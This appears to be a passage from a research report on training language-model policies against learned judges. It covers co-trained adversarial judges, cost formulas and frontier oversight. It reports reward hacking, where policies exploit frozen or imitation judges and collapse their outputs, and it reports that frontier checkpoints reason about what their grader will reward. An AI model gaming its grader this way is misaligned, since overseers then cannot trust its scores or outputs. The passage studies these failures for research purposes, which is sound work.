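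Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, trained the judge and the policy at the same time. Their method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), needs a collection of good reference answers. The judge sees a question and one answer, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the collection rather than from the policy. This probability is the policy's reward. The judge keeps training on the policy's latest answers, so if a trick earns the policy a high reward, the judge soon trains on answers that use it and learns to recognise it.

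They tested this on three tasks with known solutions, which they kept out of the judge's training. The policies had to multiply four-digit numbers, write code that combines given numbers to reach a target, and work out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The table gives accuracy, except for the coding task, where it gives the average reward out of 1 from an automatic checker.

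| Task | Policy | With a judge of the same size | With the large judge | With an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) | 0.938 |
| Target number | 1.7B | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) | 0.858 |
| Chemical formula | 8B | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) | 0.679 |

On the coding task, the judge that matched the exact checker had 19 times as many parameters as the policy. A 14-billion-parameter judge came close, while training with smaller judges levelled off or got worse. In chemistry, by contrast, even a judge of the policy's own size did better than the exact checker. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is because the judge can give different scores to several wrong answers, whereas an exact checker gives them all zero and GRPO learns nothing. (Simply training the policy to copy the reference answers worked better still, at 0.945.)

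The comparison favors RAL because the researchers trained it for longer than the versions with an exact checker and reported each run's best held-out result, which a developer without the true answers couldn't identify. They also didn't test frozen judges on these three tasks, so the results don't separate the benefit of a larger judge from the benefit of updating it.

They did use a frozen judge in a fourth experiment, in which an 8-billion-parameter policy wrote abstracts of scientific papers. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the policy's instructions didn't mention this. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as a frozen judge, the reward rose steadily while the abstracts became more alike. By the end, 125 of 128 were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a 14-billion-parameter judge that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and they stayed varied.

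Haiku was probably the more capable model at the start, and the researchers had even told it that the real abstracts were biomedical, so the result is a good sign that fresh training data can matter more than general ability. However, updating wasn't the only difference between the judges, because Haiku gave all-or-nothing verdicts on pairs of abstracts, while the other judge gave graded scores to single abstracts. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* also found that policies did better when their judge had trained on fresh answers from the policy itself.

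RAL's largest experiment suggests that updating the judge mostly removes exploits after the policy has found them. A 32-billion-parameter policy wrote abstracts for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title, and the judge had 235 billion parameters. The judge's accuracy on the policy's current abstracts repeatedly fell as the policy found new ways to fool it, then recovered as it learned to recognise them. Its accuracy on older abstracts stayed high. Similarly, when KataGo's developers trained it against one ring attack, new variations appeared. RAL has the advantage that the judge can respond within the same training run.

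A large lead can even be a problem in this design, because if the judge recognises every generated answer with near certainty, its scores give the policy little guidance. Bou and colleagues therefore paused most of the judge's updates whenever its accuracy rose above a threshold (75% or 90% in the three tasks with exact checkers).

The judge also rewards resemblance to the references, which isn't the same as quality. Biomedical researchers mistook RAL's grant abstracts for real ones 55% of the time, compared with 21–37% for three frontier models. But the policy was given only the title, so any preliminary findings in its abstracts were made up. Christiano noticed a related weakness in adversarial training in 2016. If a judge can't tell an original picture from a disguised copy, training it to separate the model's pictures from real ones won't teach it to penalise copying.

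### What a stronger judge costs

The computation needed to read or write a token is roughly proportional to a model's size. The cost of judging an answer, relative to the cost of writing it, is therefore about

number of readings × (judge's size / policy's size) × (tokens the judge reads and writes / tokens the policy writes)

Suppose a policy writes 4,000 tokens, mostly reasoning, and the judge reads only the question and the final answer, which total 500 tokens.

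| Judge | Judging cost ÷ writing cost |
|---|---|
| 19 times larger, immediate verdict | 2.4 |
| Same size, writes a 4,000-token analysis | 1.1 |
| Same size, writes 64 such analyses | 72 |
| 19 times larger, writes one such analysis | 21 |

A much larger judge can use fairly little compute if it answers immediately, as RAL's judges do, although RAL also needs compute to train the judge. But judges that gave immediate verdicts were easy to exploit in several of the earlier experiments with frozen weights. Repeated analysis takes far more compute, so Shao and colleagues used it to label proofs for training the verifier, then used the improved verifier to score the prover.

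Prices vary just as widely. In the cheap-verifier study, the golden protocol cost about 300 times as much per task as Gemma 4 26B.

Christiano proposed consulting the expensive overseer rarely. If it costs 1,000 times as much as the model but scores only one answer in 10,000, it adds 10% to the cost of training. He allowed another 10% for other overheads. A cheaper model would have to learn from those few scores and supply the rest.

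A policy trained against a smaller imitation of the judge can learn to exploit the imitation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy did this with a small imitation of GPT-OSS-120B, and its exploit also worked on the original. Occasional fresh scores from the original judge would correct mistakes that only the imitation makes, but not mistakes that both make. The formula for the benefit of regular retraining has the same limitation, because it assumes that the new labels are correct.

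### The strongest model has no stronger judge

A lab training a small model can use a frontier model as its judge, but a lab training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. It has to give its judge an advantage in some other way, such as more thinking time, reference answers, a critic or fresh training data.

Some developers no longer have judges stronger than their own models on their own tasks. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson technical report* describes models built from openly released ones, sometimes with other open models as judges. The company says that its models eventually surpassed the open models used in development and may replace them in future versions. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, so a judge would normally start level with the model in training or slightly behind it.

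A policy trained against a frontier judge may also reason about how to score well with it. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about what their grader will reward without special prompting. This makes it less safe to assume that they will find exploits only by accident, though it doesn't prove that they can fool the grader.

A laboratory in this position has to choose between two imperfect judges. A copy of its newest model is as capable as the policy and can read each answer many times, but Lu and colleagues' results suggest that it probably shares many of the policy's blind spots. A model from another developer may have different blind spots, but it will probably be less capable, and Zhou's experiments suggest that many exploits would fool it too.

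If Wang's results hold for larger models, a judge's accuracy on the policy's answers matters more than its lead over the policy. Extra thinking can provide that accuracy when answers are easier to check than to produce, as proofs often are. It helps much less when checking is harder than producing, as with Christiano's copied picture, because the judge could search for the original for a very long time and still not find it.
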